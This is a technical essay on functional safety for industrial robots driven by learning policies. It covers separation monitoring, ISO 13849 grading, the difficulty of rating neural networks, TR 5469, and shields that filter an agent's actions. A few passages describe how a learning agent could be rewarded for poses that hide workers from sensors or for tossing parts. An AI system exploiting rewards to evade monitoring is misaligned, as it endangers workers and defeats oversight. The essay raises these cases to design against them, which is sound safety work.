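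Restarting needs its own rule because if the robot stops and restarts at the same distance, a worker standing there can make it stop and start repeatedly just by shifting their weight. Svarny and colleagues had their robot obey a stricter command at once but filtered the signal before letting it speed up again, to make sure the person had left. Hartmann and colleagues list a restart interlock among the safety functions new in the 2025 edition of Part 1.

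### Fixed zones and continuously computed distances

Most factories keep this distance with a fixed zone on the floor. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field, where an intrusion stops the robot, and often an outer warning field, where an intrusion slows it. The scanner doesn't track the arm's position, so the field has to allow for the arm's full reach. For the KUKA arm, Svarny and colleagues added the 0.8 m reach to the 1.17 m and got a stop zone of 1.97 m around the base, before any allowance for body size. When they measured from the moving parts of the arm instead, 1.17 m was enough.

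The comparison used a mock task in which an operator repeatedly reached in to replace an object. The two set-ups that tracked body parts and slowed the robot before stopping it finished faster than the other collaborative set-ups. The faster of the two stopped the robot only when the operator's head came close. For other body parts, it slowed the arm to 0.42 m/s, below the speed calculated to be tolerable for contact with the chest. This was a laboratory demonstration with cameras that were not safety-rated.

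A system can also recompute the required distance after every movement, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* describes. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) cite one such controller that cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a static version of ISO/TS 15066, and by up to 26.5% compared with a similar dynamic method. They note that researchers usually test these controllers in simulation or on a single laboratory arm, where the person's position is already known.

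In a working factory, each field configuration has to pass an acceptance test, so somebody chooses it once and leaves it. A large field lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep walking into it. Fewer people walk into a small field, but the robot then has to move more slowly or brake harder, which may not be possible with a heavy payload. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people stood over several shifts in two production cells, then proposed new fields based on the recordings. In one cell, the safety distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. The camera only provides information to the engineer who sets the field, so its mistakes cannot make the cell unsafe.

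The researchers could not find a third company to take part. Firms worried about data protection, and the two that did take part were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. If a 9% gain barely justifies one reassessment, few companies will accept one after every update to a learning agent's policy.

### Which premises survive a learning agent

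SSM needs an upper bound on how long the robot takes to stop and on how fast a person can approach, but it doesn't need a prediction of what the robot will do. An exploratory motion at 1 m/s takes no longer to stop than a programmed one at the same speed, with the same load and pose. The stop command must come from a controller that the policy cannot override. If it does, SSM suits an exploring agent at least as well as force limiting does. Programs that check an agent's actions in advance, using reachability analysis or barrier functions, also need information about how the robot stops.

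*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes running learned controllers on a live electric-motor line without a fence. A two-armed robot inserted and soldered cables for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors. It slowed or paused when workers came to load or collect parts, then resumed on its own. The slowdown and stop zones applied equally to learned and pre-taught motions. But the controllers had learned from human demonstrations, so the run did not test exploration near people. The monitor that detected people was also a neural network, and whether such a component can perform a safety function is a separate question.

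A learning robot can break the assumed bound on stopping time and distance more easily than the other premises. An arm takes longer to stop when it is stretched out or carries more. Under ISO 13855, an integrator who measures the stopping time uses the highest of ten measurements, according to Drives and Controls. Ten stops at the worst point of the path are informative for a robot that repeats a program, but for a learner they cover only the motions it made that day. Suppose it later swings a heavier part with the arm extended, and braking takes 0.5 s over 0.25 m. The required distance rises from 1.19 m to 1.61 m, so a monitor set for 1.19 m triggers the stop with 0.42 m too little separation.

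The 2025 edition of Part 1 addresses this. Hartmann and colleagues list limits on stopping time and stopping distance among its new safety functions. A controller with such a limit can reduce the arm's speed in any pose from which the arm would otherwise take too long to stop. The controller must still have the correct payload setting. If the agent picks up a 10 kg tray while the controller is set for 2 kg, the calculated stopping time will be too short.

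The integrator can also use 1.61 m throughout, which takes up an extra 0.42 m of floor. That is a small loss compared with the worst case for force limiting, which cut the permitted speed of the Panda arm to about 6% of its best value.

A distance computed from the robot's current speed can be too short if the arm accelerates before it brakes. At 0.5 m/s the example robot needs 0.79 m. If the policy accelerates the arm at 5 m/s² during the 0.1 s reaction time, the arm is moving at 1 m/s when braking begins, and the required distance is 1.17 m. The integrator can look up where a programmed robot accelerates, but an agent that adds noise to its commands may accelerate anywhere. The safe choice is to calculate the distance from the highest speed the arm could reach before braking starts, using limits on speed or acceleration that a separate controller enforces.

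The monitor also has to account for anything the robot is holding. If it measures only to the gripper and the agent picks up a 60 cm rod by one end, a worker 1.19 m from the gripper may be only 0.59 m from the tip. An agent rewarded for speed may also learn to toss parts into a bin because that is faster than placing them. The formula's separation distance doesn't cover a part in flight, and stopping the arm doesn't stop a part it has already released. Restricting what the gripper can pick up and preventing it from opening while the arm moves fast would deal with both problems.

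The policy can affect detection because the arm and its load can block a sensor's view. Svarny and colleagues arranged their laboratory to minimise this and warned that a hidden body part could lead to a wrong distance. With a written program, an integrator can check the path for blind spots. A learner can create new ones, and training may even favour them. If the system treats an unseen person as absent, the robot avoids slowing down whenever its pose hides a worker from the camera, so the agent collects more reward, even if it has no concept of hiding. Treating every unseen area as occupied removes that advantage but causes the extra stops that the NIST group wanted to avoid. Mounting scanners where the arm cannot get in front of them is a simpler answer.

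A policy has the least influence over the person's speed. The 1.6 m/s figure is an assumption about people, and it is equally wrong for any robot when somebody runs. If the person in the example moved at 3 m/s, the required separation would be 1.75 m. A learning robot might make people exceed the assumed speed more often, for instance by startling them with unfamiliar motions or by stopping so dependably that they begin to reach in without looking, but neither effect is specific to learning.

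The formula fits a fixed arm much better than a walking robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and the phase of its stride, and that the robot may itself be walking towards the person. Some robots cannot simply stop, and in a humanoid the learned component helps determine how long stopping takes.

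### A robot that keeps stopping

A policy can satisfy all these premises and keep workers safe but still get little work done. Suppose the agent learns a short route that brings the arm within 1.1 m of where a worker usually stands. At 1 m/s the arm needs 1.19 m of separation, so it stops. The worker leans back, the arm restarts, and a moment later it stops again.

Bajrami and colleagues measure the time lost to each stop, including stopping, restarting and getting back up to speed. In their cells, people passing through caused avoidable stops, and an engineer could redraw the monitored field to suit those people's habits. If the monitor measures distance from the moving arm, however, the boundary moves with the arm, so where stops happen depends on the robot's policy. When a learning robot's policy changes, a map of last month's stops may no longer show where stops will happen.

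Scaling the speed continuously helps a good deal. At 1.1 m the formula allows 0.90 m/s, so the arm could slow by a tenth instead of stopping. With a fixed stop zone, it can only run at full speed or stop. Whether the agent then learns to choose another route depends on how its training scores the interruptions.

Frequent stops can also reduce the safety margin. Stops that use the mechanical brakes wear them down, and Drives and Controls lists declining braking torque as one reason to add a supplement to the distance. An integrator who set that supplement for a few stops an hour should check it again if the policy causes hundreds. A manager whose robot stops every few minutes also has a motive to shrink the protective field. Counting the stops and investigating any sudden rise would catch both problems early, without access to the policy.

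Under pure separation monitoring, some tasks require the robot to stop. A robot that hands parts to a worker has to come within arm's reach, where it may not move while the worker is present. It could stop and let the worker reach for the part. If it has to keep moving, the integrator needs to switch to force limiting at close range, as Svarny and colleagues did. Their robot began slowing at 1.33 m, not counting the allowance for body size. Inside that distance, the permitted speed again depends on the load, the shape of the tool and whether a hand could be trapped, all of which the agent can change.

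## Safety-rated controllers and whether a learned component can be one

Force limiting and separation monitoring both rely on a controller that the policy cannot override. If that controller fails without anyone noticing, nothing enforces the speed cap or triggers the stop, so standards require builders to show that such a failure is very unlikely. Builders can calculate the probability from component data for switches, relays and processors, but not for a neural network. Yet a network may be the only practical way to get some of the information the two methods need, such as whether the shape beside the gripper is a hand or a workpiece.

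### How a safety function gets its grade

A safety rating applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor that detects a problem to the part that stops the motor. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels (PL), from a to e, each corresponding to a range of PFHd, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the function from working when needed, so a broken wire that only halts the robot doesn't count. IEC 62061 rates the same functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and these levels correspond to PLs.

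| Performance level | PFHd (per hour) | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | none |
| b | $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 2 |
| e | below $10^{-7}$ | 3 |

If 1,000 robots ran continuously for a year at the upper limit of the dangerous failure rate for PL d, the safety function would fail dangerously about nine times across the fleet. At the upper limit for PL e, it would fail dangerously about once.

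The PFHd depends partly on redundancy, which ISO 13849-1 divides into categories. In categories B and 1, one fault can disable the function. Category 2 adds a regular self-test. Category 3 requires that no single fault disables the function, which usually means two channels. Category 4 also requires the system to detect faults before they accumulate. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself, for instance by comparing two contacts behind the same button.

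Builders also need the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel, MTTFd. Manufacturers of electronic parts state a failure rate. For parts that wear out with use, such as contactors (heavy relays that switch the power to the motors), the formula is

$$\text{MTTF}_d = \frac{B_{10d}}{0.1\,n_{op}}$$

where $B_{10d}$ is the number of operations after which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously, and $n_{op}$ is the number of operations per year.

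Redundancy helps less if one event, such as an overheated cabinet, can disable both channels. Suppose each of two contactors fails dangerously with a probability of $10^{-7}$ per hour, and a tenth of those failures affect both contactors at once. The pair then fails dangerously with a probability of at least $10^{-8}$ per hour, so the second contactor makes a dangerous failure at most ten times less likely. To address these common-cause failures, ISO 13849-1 requires a redundant design to score at least 65 points on a checklist.

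The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for all robots. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition keeps PL d or SIL 2 for most robots, now called Class II, but accepts PL b or SIL 1 for Class I. A Class I robot's arm weighs at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 250 mm/s. The lower grade is reasonable for blunt contact, since 50 N is below even the 65 N limit for the face. It is harder to justify for an agent that chooses its own grasps. If the agent holds a part with a 0.2 cm² corner pointing forward, 50 N produces 250 N/cm², more than twice the pressure limit for the face.

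A policy can also lower a safety function's grade without access to that function. A contactor with a $B_{10d}$ of one million operations that opens once an hour around the clock has an MTTFd of about 1,140 years. If a policy moves the arm too close to a worker so often that the contactor opens once a minute, the MTTFd drops to 19 years, below the 30 years that category 4 requires. Builders can avoid this wear by having the drives make routine stops with the power on. Category 2 has a different weakness. Its calculation assumes either at least a hundred self-tests for each time the safety function has to act, or a test at the moment it acts, and a policy update can make stops too frequent to meet the first condition.

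### The emergency-stop sum

Siemens publishes a worked example for an emergency stop, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reproduces. A stop button with two contacts detects the demand, a fail-safe controller evaluates it, and two contactors react by cutting the power. The function fails if any of these three subsystems fails, so their probabilities add up:

$$\underbrace{9.06\times10^{-10}}_{\text{detection}}+\underbrace{5.00\times10^{-9}}_{\text{evaluation}}+\underbrace{1.45\times10^{-9}}_{\text{reaction}}\approx 7.4\times10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

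The evaluation term is the sum of $2\times10^{-9}$ for the processor and its safety communication, $1\times10^{-9}$ for the input module and $2\times10^{-9}$ for the output module. The total across all terms is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of operation, which is only 7% of the maximum rate PL e allows.

Under IEC 62061 the same hardware comes to $1.24\times10^{-8}$ per hour, which is still SIL 3. But the reaction term is five times higher than under ISO 13849-1 and the detection term is almost eight times lower, so the grade is more trustworthy than the exact figure.

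A safety function's total PFHd can't be calculated unless every subsystem has a value. Cutting the power to a humanoid makes it fall, so its balancing controller has to take the place of the contactors. Nobody has established a PFHd for that controller, so the whole function can't be graded, however reliable the button and the fail-safe controller are. A neural network in the detection subsystem would cause the same problem.

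### Random and systematic failures

The numbers in the Siemens sum describe random hardware failures. Contacts weld together and components age. Nobody can predict which part will fail next, but the proportion of a large batch that fails each year is fairly steady.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacturing or instructions, and it recurs under the same conditions until somebody removes that cause. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, takes this definition from IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety. ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 derive from IEC 61508, according to *AI at work* (2021). If a programmer types a speed limit of 2,500 mm/s instead of 250, every robot with that software has the fault from the start. A second channel running the same code doesn't help, because it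 applies the same wrong limit.

When builders made safety functions from hardware alone, functional safety dealt mostly with random failures. Its focus moved to systematic failures as software took over. The standards prescribe how to develop software, with a written specification, reviews, and tests that trace back to each requirement, but they do not require a failure rate for it. A safety controller therefore has a PFHd for its hardware and a documented development process for its code.

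*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that, in the car industry, ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic faults, while ISO 21448 covers "functional insufficiencies" in functions that rely on complex sensors such as cameras and radar. A functional insufficiency occurs when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a person detector fails to detect somebody kneeling behind a pallet. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI and is used together with the other two.

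### Why a neural network has no failure rate to look up

A data sheet can state a PFHd for a relay but not for a neural network. The argument for this has five steps.

1. The failure rate of a component comes from counting failures among many copies of it under stated conditions.
2. The count predicts future failures because their causes are wear and chance, which act at about the same rate in any machine that uses the part within its ratings.
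3. A frozen network doesn't wear out. On working hardware, every copy gives the same output for the same input, on the first day and on the thousandth.
4. A wrong output is therefore a systematic failure. It goes back to the training data or the design, and only new training or a new design removes it.
5. The number of wrong outputs per hour depends on how often the inputs that cause them occur, which is a fact about the workplace as well as the network.

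A manufacturer can still state a PFHd for the processor that runs the network. That figure covers faults such as memory errors that corrupt the network's parameters, but not errors the network makes even when the processor works perfectly.

The usual remedies for random failures also stop working. If two channels run copies of the same network on the same image, they make the same mistake, so the common-cause share is 100% rather than 10%, and comparing their outputs detects nothing. Two different networks do better, but if they learned from similar images, they probably make many of the same mistakes, and no data sheet lists how many.

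The standards accept ordinary software, which also fails systematically, because reviewers can check the code against a specification. But nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, what a person looks like. An ISO/IEC report describes functions that contain AI as "less specification-driven and more driven by observation of the data", and lists the missing specification and limited test coverage among the main problems of verifying them. So the network has neither a failure rate nor, for now, the kind of development record that the standards accept in place of one.

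Another reply is to measure the rate by testing. This is possible in principle, but it takes a great many hours, and an accuracy score for single images helps little. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so PL d would require fewer than one miss in about 100 billion pictures if every miss were dangerous and independent of the others. A single miss rarely matters, because the next picture arrives a thirtieth of a second later, but misses are not independent. A detector that overlooks a worker in a reflective apron will probably overlook the same worker in the next sixty pictures, which is long enough for an injury. To convert accuracy to a PFHd, a tester would have to know how misses cluster and how often people wear such aprons.

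A learning robot makes this worse because its policy helps determine the detector's inputs. Training can favour poses from which the detector misses people, just as it can favour poses that block a scanner's view. A network has many more such weak spots than a laser scanner, and they are harder to find in advance. Error rates from a test set are reliable only if the inputs at work resemble the test inputs, but the agent's training can shift the working inputs towards cases where the detector fails.

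### An unrated controller under a rated monitor

The standard workaround is to keep the network out of the safety function. An unrated controller moves the robot, and a rated monitor with a much simpler job stops the robot at a limit, so nobody has to understand the controller.

The design descends from Simplex, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Papers on certifying changing systems, such as *ARC-2* (2026), still cite it. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller that is too complex to verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. Decision logic monitors the machine's state and leaves the complex controller in charge as long as the simple one could still recover. When the state nears the limit of what the simple controller can recover from, the logic switches to that controller. Sha's example from aviation was the Boeing 777, whose backup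 flight controller used control laws based on those of the older 747. In a fixed robot arm, the simple controller can be little more than a brake. Shields, which check each of an agent's actions before the robot carries it out, are a more elaborate version of the same idea.

For the separation to work, the monitor needs its own rated sensors and must act on the motors downstream of the policy. The policy must not be able to change the monitor's settings, and the monitor must step in early enough for the arm to stop in time.

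Builders can add unrated protection on top of the rated safety functions, but they can't count it in the safety calculation. The humanoid in the Siemens group's test cell has a lidar-based obstacle stop, which the group leaves out of the calculation because nobody has established its performance level, diagnostic coverage or independence. DGUV's rule against counting a robot's learned slowing behavior follows the same logic.

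Manufacturers want this kind of arrangement because fixed programs cope badly with variation. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi to bring AI-based controllers into industrial robots. According to the institute, statically programmed robots cannot compensate for varying material quality or changing production requirements.

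The design's weakness is that a monitor enforces limits only on what it measures, and a speed monitor doesn't detect a blade in the gripper. To protect against the blade, the safety function needs more information about the scene, and providing that information reintroduces learned components.

### What TR 5469 and its successor provide

Standards bodies were slow to address whether a learned component can be a safety-rated controller. *AI at work* notes that the only safety-critical functions mentioned in ISO/IEC's 2020 overview of trustworthy AI were classic ones such as light barriers. In 2024, TR 5469 reported that mature functional safety standards still did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it.

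TR 5469 considers three uses of AI. A builder can put AI inside a safety function, use a conventional safety function to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, or use AI to help design safety functions. TR 5469 then sorts applications by usage level. The table lists each level with an example from a robot cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions | A network detects a person and triggers the stop |
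| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A network reports that a scanner window is dirty |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that makes automated decisions | A learning program generates the stop logic |
| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions | A program suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A policy's motions determine how often the monitor stops the robot |
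| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A program on a separate computer counts finished parts |

The report also sorts the technology itself into three classes. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains that engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely with existing functional safety methods, Class II only in part, and Class III not at all. A fitted curve that gives an arm's braking distance from its speed and load could be Class I, because the physics is known and an engineer can check the whole range, but a deep network that detects people is not Class I. Where builders cannot directly show compliance with existing standards, TR 5469 proposes that they choose the properties the system needs and derive acceptance criteria for each of three stages, from creating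 the model to running it.

Flehmig and colleagues apply the scheme to refuelling ships with hydrogen. Their learned models forecast how a leak will spread so that operators can act early. A separate emergency shutdown with conventional logic closes the valves if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. Flehmig and colleagues assign the models to level D and note that this level even allows models to update while in use. That would make level D an attractive label for a robot policy that adapts online.

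However, level D seems too lenient in both cases. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The hydrogen forecast is meant to help operators avoid the emergency shutdown, and a robot's policy determines how often the arm reaches a limit. An integrator who classifies a learning policy as level D has no reason to check the wear on the contactors or the test rate that category 2 assumes.

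Flehmig and colleagues list three patterns from TR 5469 for the structure around a learned component. In the first, a conventional backup takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions, as in Simplex. In the second, a supervisor keeps the actions within fixed limits. In the third, a voter combines several learned components, but this is the least reassuring pattern if all the components learned from the same data.

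TR 5469 is advice, and nobody can certify a product against it, although the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the text unchanged as an Indian Standard. ISO and IEC are now writing a technical specification, TS 22440, whose Part 1 contains requirements. According to DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers nearly the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, adds verification to the third, and is meant for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, including on how security threats can affect safety. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

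Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will consist of examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still listed the specification as a committee draft. The technical content can still change at that stage, so builders don't yet have a settled procedure for putting a network into a safety function.

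### Predicting whether a robot can still stop

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current state. An emergency stop starts a fallback controller meant to bring the robot to a stable stance, but from some states the robot falls or collides with something instead. They used a learned predictor because an exact calculation is impractical for a robot with 29 joints.

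The robot's task was to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. The researchers replayed moments of this task in a simulator, triggered the fallback controller at each and recorded whether the robot reached its stance unharmed. They trained the network on these labels, then repeatedly collected more data from the moments where the network had done badly and retrained it. This method gave nearly the same accuracy as sampling evenly from the same runs, with over 40% less data.

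The network outputs a score, and a threshold determines when the monitor triggers a stop. Setting it means trading missed dangers against false alarms.

| Threshold | Unstoppable states caught | Stoppable states passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% |
| 0.49 | 98.44% | 78.56% |
| 0.51 | 96.46% | 88.32% |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% |
| 0.55 | 89.14% | 96.82% |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% |

Sun and colleagues argue that catching more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2. This appears to fit the IEC 61508 scale for functions that have to act no more than once a year, on which SIL 2 means a 0.1% to 1% probability of failure each time. But machine safety functions usually have to act much more often, so IEC 62061 grades them by dangerous failures per hour. If the robot approached an unstoppable state once an hour, a monitor that missed 0.62% of such states would fail dangerously 0.0062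 times an hour, about 6,000 times the SIL 2 limit. Once an hour is an optimistic assumption, because when the group sampled moments evenly along the task in simulation, about 28% of them were unstoppable.

The monitor's accuracy also depends on conditions. When floor friction was higher than in training, the share of unsafe states it caught fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. On the physical robot it caught 94.1% and passed 70% of the safe states, but over only five test runs. Three of the paper's co-authors, all at Siemens, also wrote the later *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. That paper rightly says that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but "does not by itself furnish a certifiable PFHD/DC argument" (DC is diagnostic coverage).

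*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot attempt a normal stop only if two predictors both allow it. One estimates the probability that the stop will succeed, and the other estimates how close the robot is to falling. In simulation, the stop itself succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 trials from unfamiliar postures, and the predictors wrongly allowed 3.89% of the stops that were going to fail.

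Two predictors that must agree resemble the two channels of category 3, but these two learned from the same simulated trials and read the same sensors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.971 and 0.969 separately and 0.972 together. If their mistakes were largely independent, combining them should have helped much more, so they probably fail on many of the same cases.

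The two studies differ in how much they depend on the robot's policy. Sun and colleagues trained their monitor on states that one fixed policy visits, so its accuracy is unknown once that policy changes. Long and colleagues define a stoppable state only by the state and a fixed stopping controller, so a new task policy doesn't make the labels wrong, though it can still lead the robot into states that the predictors had little training on. Predictors trained on walking scored about 0.95 when the robot imitated human motions, but those trained on the imitated motions scored only 0.83 and 0.86 on walking.

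### Should safety functions include learned components?

The case for admitting learned components is that they can supply information no rated device provides. Flehmig and colleagues note that a conventional controller may not handle unstructured data such as images reliably. For the Panda arm, knowing which body part was near and whether it could recoil raised the permitted speed from 0.10 m/s to about 1.7 m/s, and a light curtain can't detect either. Kim and colleagues' soldering robot already relied on a neural network to detect approaching workers in a live factory. Even if such networks are never graded, companies can still install them as extras, and then nobody has to meet any standard for how well they work.

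Others would keep AI out of the role entirely, a position stated in the title of EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). The best reason for this view is that a grade lets an integrator who buys a PL d scanner rely on it in any workplace within its specification, without studying how it works. A network's test results hold only for conditions like those in the test, so each buyer would have to establish that the new workplace is similar enough. Rated devices are also improving. Begg (2026), in *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, reports on a certified sensor that covers three dimensions, so a flat laser beam at ankle height is no longer the only alternative to a camera with a network.

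Specifying what the network's output is allowed to do resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose a rated scanner stops the robot at a fixed distance, and a network can trigger additional stops. If the network misses somebody, the scanner still protects them just as it would without the network. The network needs no safety rating for this role, and integrators can use it today. The drawbacks are false alarms, extra wear on the stopping hardware and, for a humanoid, the danger of the stop itself.

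A network that can relax a limit, however, performs a safety function and needs a grade. In the force-limiting example, the robot could move nine times as fast near a hand that was free to recoil as near a trapped one. If a network determines which case applies and gets it wrong, no other part of the system corrects the mistake. There is currently no accepted way to grade such a network. Unfortunately, companies will want this use most, because it offers the large gains in speed.

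A network that keeps learning inside the safety function is even harder to defend. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation, because the function gradually drifts from the behaviour that engineers tested. Freezing the network solves that problem only if the policy beside it also stops learning. The policy's arm movements determine the viewpoint of a person detector on the robot's wrist, so after a policy update, workers may appear at angles that the detector's tests did not cover. The integrator would then have to test the detector again, even though none of its parameters had changed.

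## Filtering the actions of a learning agent

A shield checks each action that a learning agent proposes and replaces those it cannot verify as safe. Like a safety-rated speed monitor, it works whatever the policy commands. But a speed monitor enforces one fixed limit, while a shield calculates whether a motion could hurt the people nearby at that moment, so the robot can move faster and closer to them. Researchers have built both of the standards' main methods into shields, first stopping the robot before contact and later limiting the energy of contact. They have proved that some of these shields keep people safe, under assumptions that vary between designs.

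### Never moving without a verified way to stop

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) turns SSM into a shield for a six-jointed arm on a workbench. Five times a second, the agent proposes a new target position, which can move each joint by at most 0.4 radians (23 degrees). A checker runs 250 times a second, or 50 times per action. Five decisions a second are enough to plan a way around somebody, but a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 40 cm between two of the agent's actions, compared with 8 mm between two checks.

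Each check goes through these steps:

1. A planner supplies a smooth path from the arm's present position to the agent's target.
2. The checker takes the next 4 milliseconds of that path and adds a failsafe trajectory, a braking manoeuvre that keeps the arm on the same path and ends in a complete stop.
3. It calculates the space that the arm will sweep through until it has stopped.
4. It calculates every place the person could reach in the same time, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
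5. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm carries out the 4 milliseconds of motion. If they do, the arm follows the braking path that passed the previous check.

Steps 3 and 4 are examples of reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could reach instead of predicting the most likely one. The exact set is usually impossible to compute, so the checker uses a larger set that is certain to contain it. It models each arm link and body part as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Two capsules overlap if the distance between their centre lines is less than the sum of their radii, which a computer can test quickly. A whole check took 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

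Hard braking keeps the capsules small. The planner uses gentle accelerations in normal motion, but the failsafe trajectory uses the highest the manufacturer allows. The arm can therefore stop from its top joint speed of 2 radians per second in about 0.23 seconds, during which a hand could travel 0.45 m. With the gentle limits, stopping would take 1.1 seconds and the checker would have to allow for 2.3 m, so the arm would hardly ever move while someone was at the bench.

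A proof by induction shows that the shield works indefinitely. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some later check it has a verified braking path. If the new motion passes, the arm follows it for 4 milliseconds and then has a new verified braking path, because the check included one. If the new motion fails, the arm follows the old braking path and comes to rest. Either way, the arm still has a verified way to stop, so the same reasoning applies to every later check. Each check therefore has to look ahead only as far as the next standstill.

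This argument does not depend on the policy. An agent that picks its targets at random gets the same protection as a fully trained one, and updating an agent's parameters does not affect the proof.

### The simulated test

Thumm and Althoff trained agents with and without the shield in a simulator. The simulated person followed a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to a table and working with a wrench. In one task the arm had to reach random goals, and in the other the person blocked the shortest path.

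On random goals, the unshielded agent hit the person in about 20% of episodes. On the evasion task, it hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% during the second half. Penalising collisions heavily did not help. The shielded agent never hit the person with a moving arm in either task, even in the early episodes when it acted at random. On random goals, both agents eventually succeeded in about 65% of episodes. On the evasion task, only the shielded agent learned to reach the goal by going around the person, so the shield affected learning as well as safety.

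About 10% of the shielded agent's episodes on random goals ended in what Thumm and Althoff call a "safe collision", in which the person walks into an arm that has already stopped. SSM permits such collisions. The figure is a poor guide to their rate in real workplaces, because the person's movements were recorded and could not change to avoid the arm. Whether they are safe also depends on the tool, since a stationary soldering iron can still burn someone.

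The researchers used a single recording, shifting it by up to 20 cm and varying its start time by up to a second. The absence of other collisions therefore shows only that the program worked on that motion. The claim that it works for every motion below 2 m/s depends on the proof.

### Allowing contact below an energy limit

To let the robot keep working at close quarters, Thumm and colleagues kept the braking paths in their SARA shield but replaced the test that a motion must pass. For every arm link, every body part and every slice of time until the arm stops, one of these conditions has to hold:

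$$\text{no contact} \;\lor\; (\text{free contact} \land T < T_{\text{free}}) \;\lor\; (\text{possible clamping} \land T < T_{\text{clamp}})$$

Here $T$ is the kinetic energy the arm could bring to the contact, and $T_{\text{free}}$ and $T_{\text{clamp}}$ are the limits for that body part and tool shape. The whole motion fails if any slice fails.

The shield checks the arm, the person and the fixed surfaces around them to decide whether clamping is possible. It rules clamping out if the body part cannot reach the surface, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every point on the link is moving away from the surface. It has to check more than the nearest point because one end of a link can swing towards a table while the other end moves away. The shield also tests whether two links of the arm could pinch someone between them. If a person's hands might be on top of each other, it treats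 them as one thicker body part.

The distinction matters most for sharp tools. For the sharpest shape that Thumm and colleagues modelled, the limit is 0.02 joules for a trapped hand and 0.375 joules for a free one. At the effective mass of 4.26 kg that they calculated for their arm in one posture, these energies correspond to speeds of 0.10 m/s and 0.42 m/s.

Some of the limits are inconsistent, however. The table allows a wedge to hit a free hand with 2 joules but a blunt surface with only 0.49, even though a wedge is at least as harmful at the same energy. ISO set the blunt limits, while the wedge limit comes from experiments that looked for serious skin injuries. The shield enforces whatever limits it is given, and the proof does not show that those limits prevent injury.

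The simulation that gave 38.5% for a constant speed cap also tested other methods using the same recordings of people. The table shows what share of its unrestricted path the robot covered under each method.

| Method | Path covered |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Constant cap of 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last possible moment, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% |
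| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The people in the recordings had worked beside a stationary robot, so they could not react to its movements. A run with a real robot and a person at the bench gave similar results, 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for the method that avoids contact. But the arm followed a fixed pick-and-place route in both tests. An exploring agent would probably spend more time near surfaces where clamping is possible, so its share could be lower.

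Thumm and colleagues also measured contact forces by pressing four tool shapes against a device that imitated five body parts, and none of the measured forces exceeded its limit. They gave the shield the body part's position, so the results do not cover errors in finding the person.

To test free contacts, the researchers had the arm strike a pendulum and calculated the energy from how high the pendulum swung. The calculated energy stayed below the limit every time, but this is weaker evidence, because a pendulum absorbs all of the arm's energy only if the collision is elastic and the two masses match. At higher speeds the readings fell well below the limit, which the researchers suggest may mean the collisions were not elastic. If so, the arm carried more energy than the readings showed.

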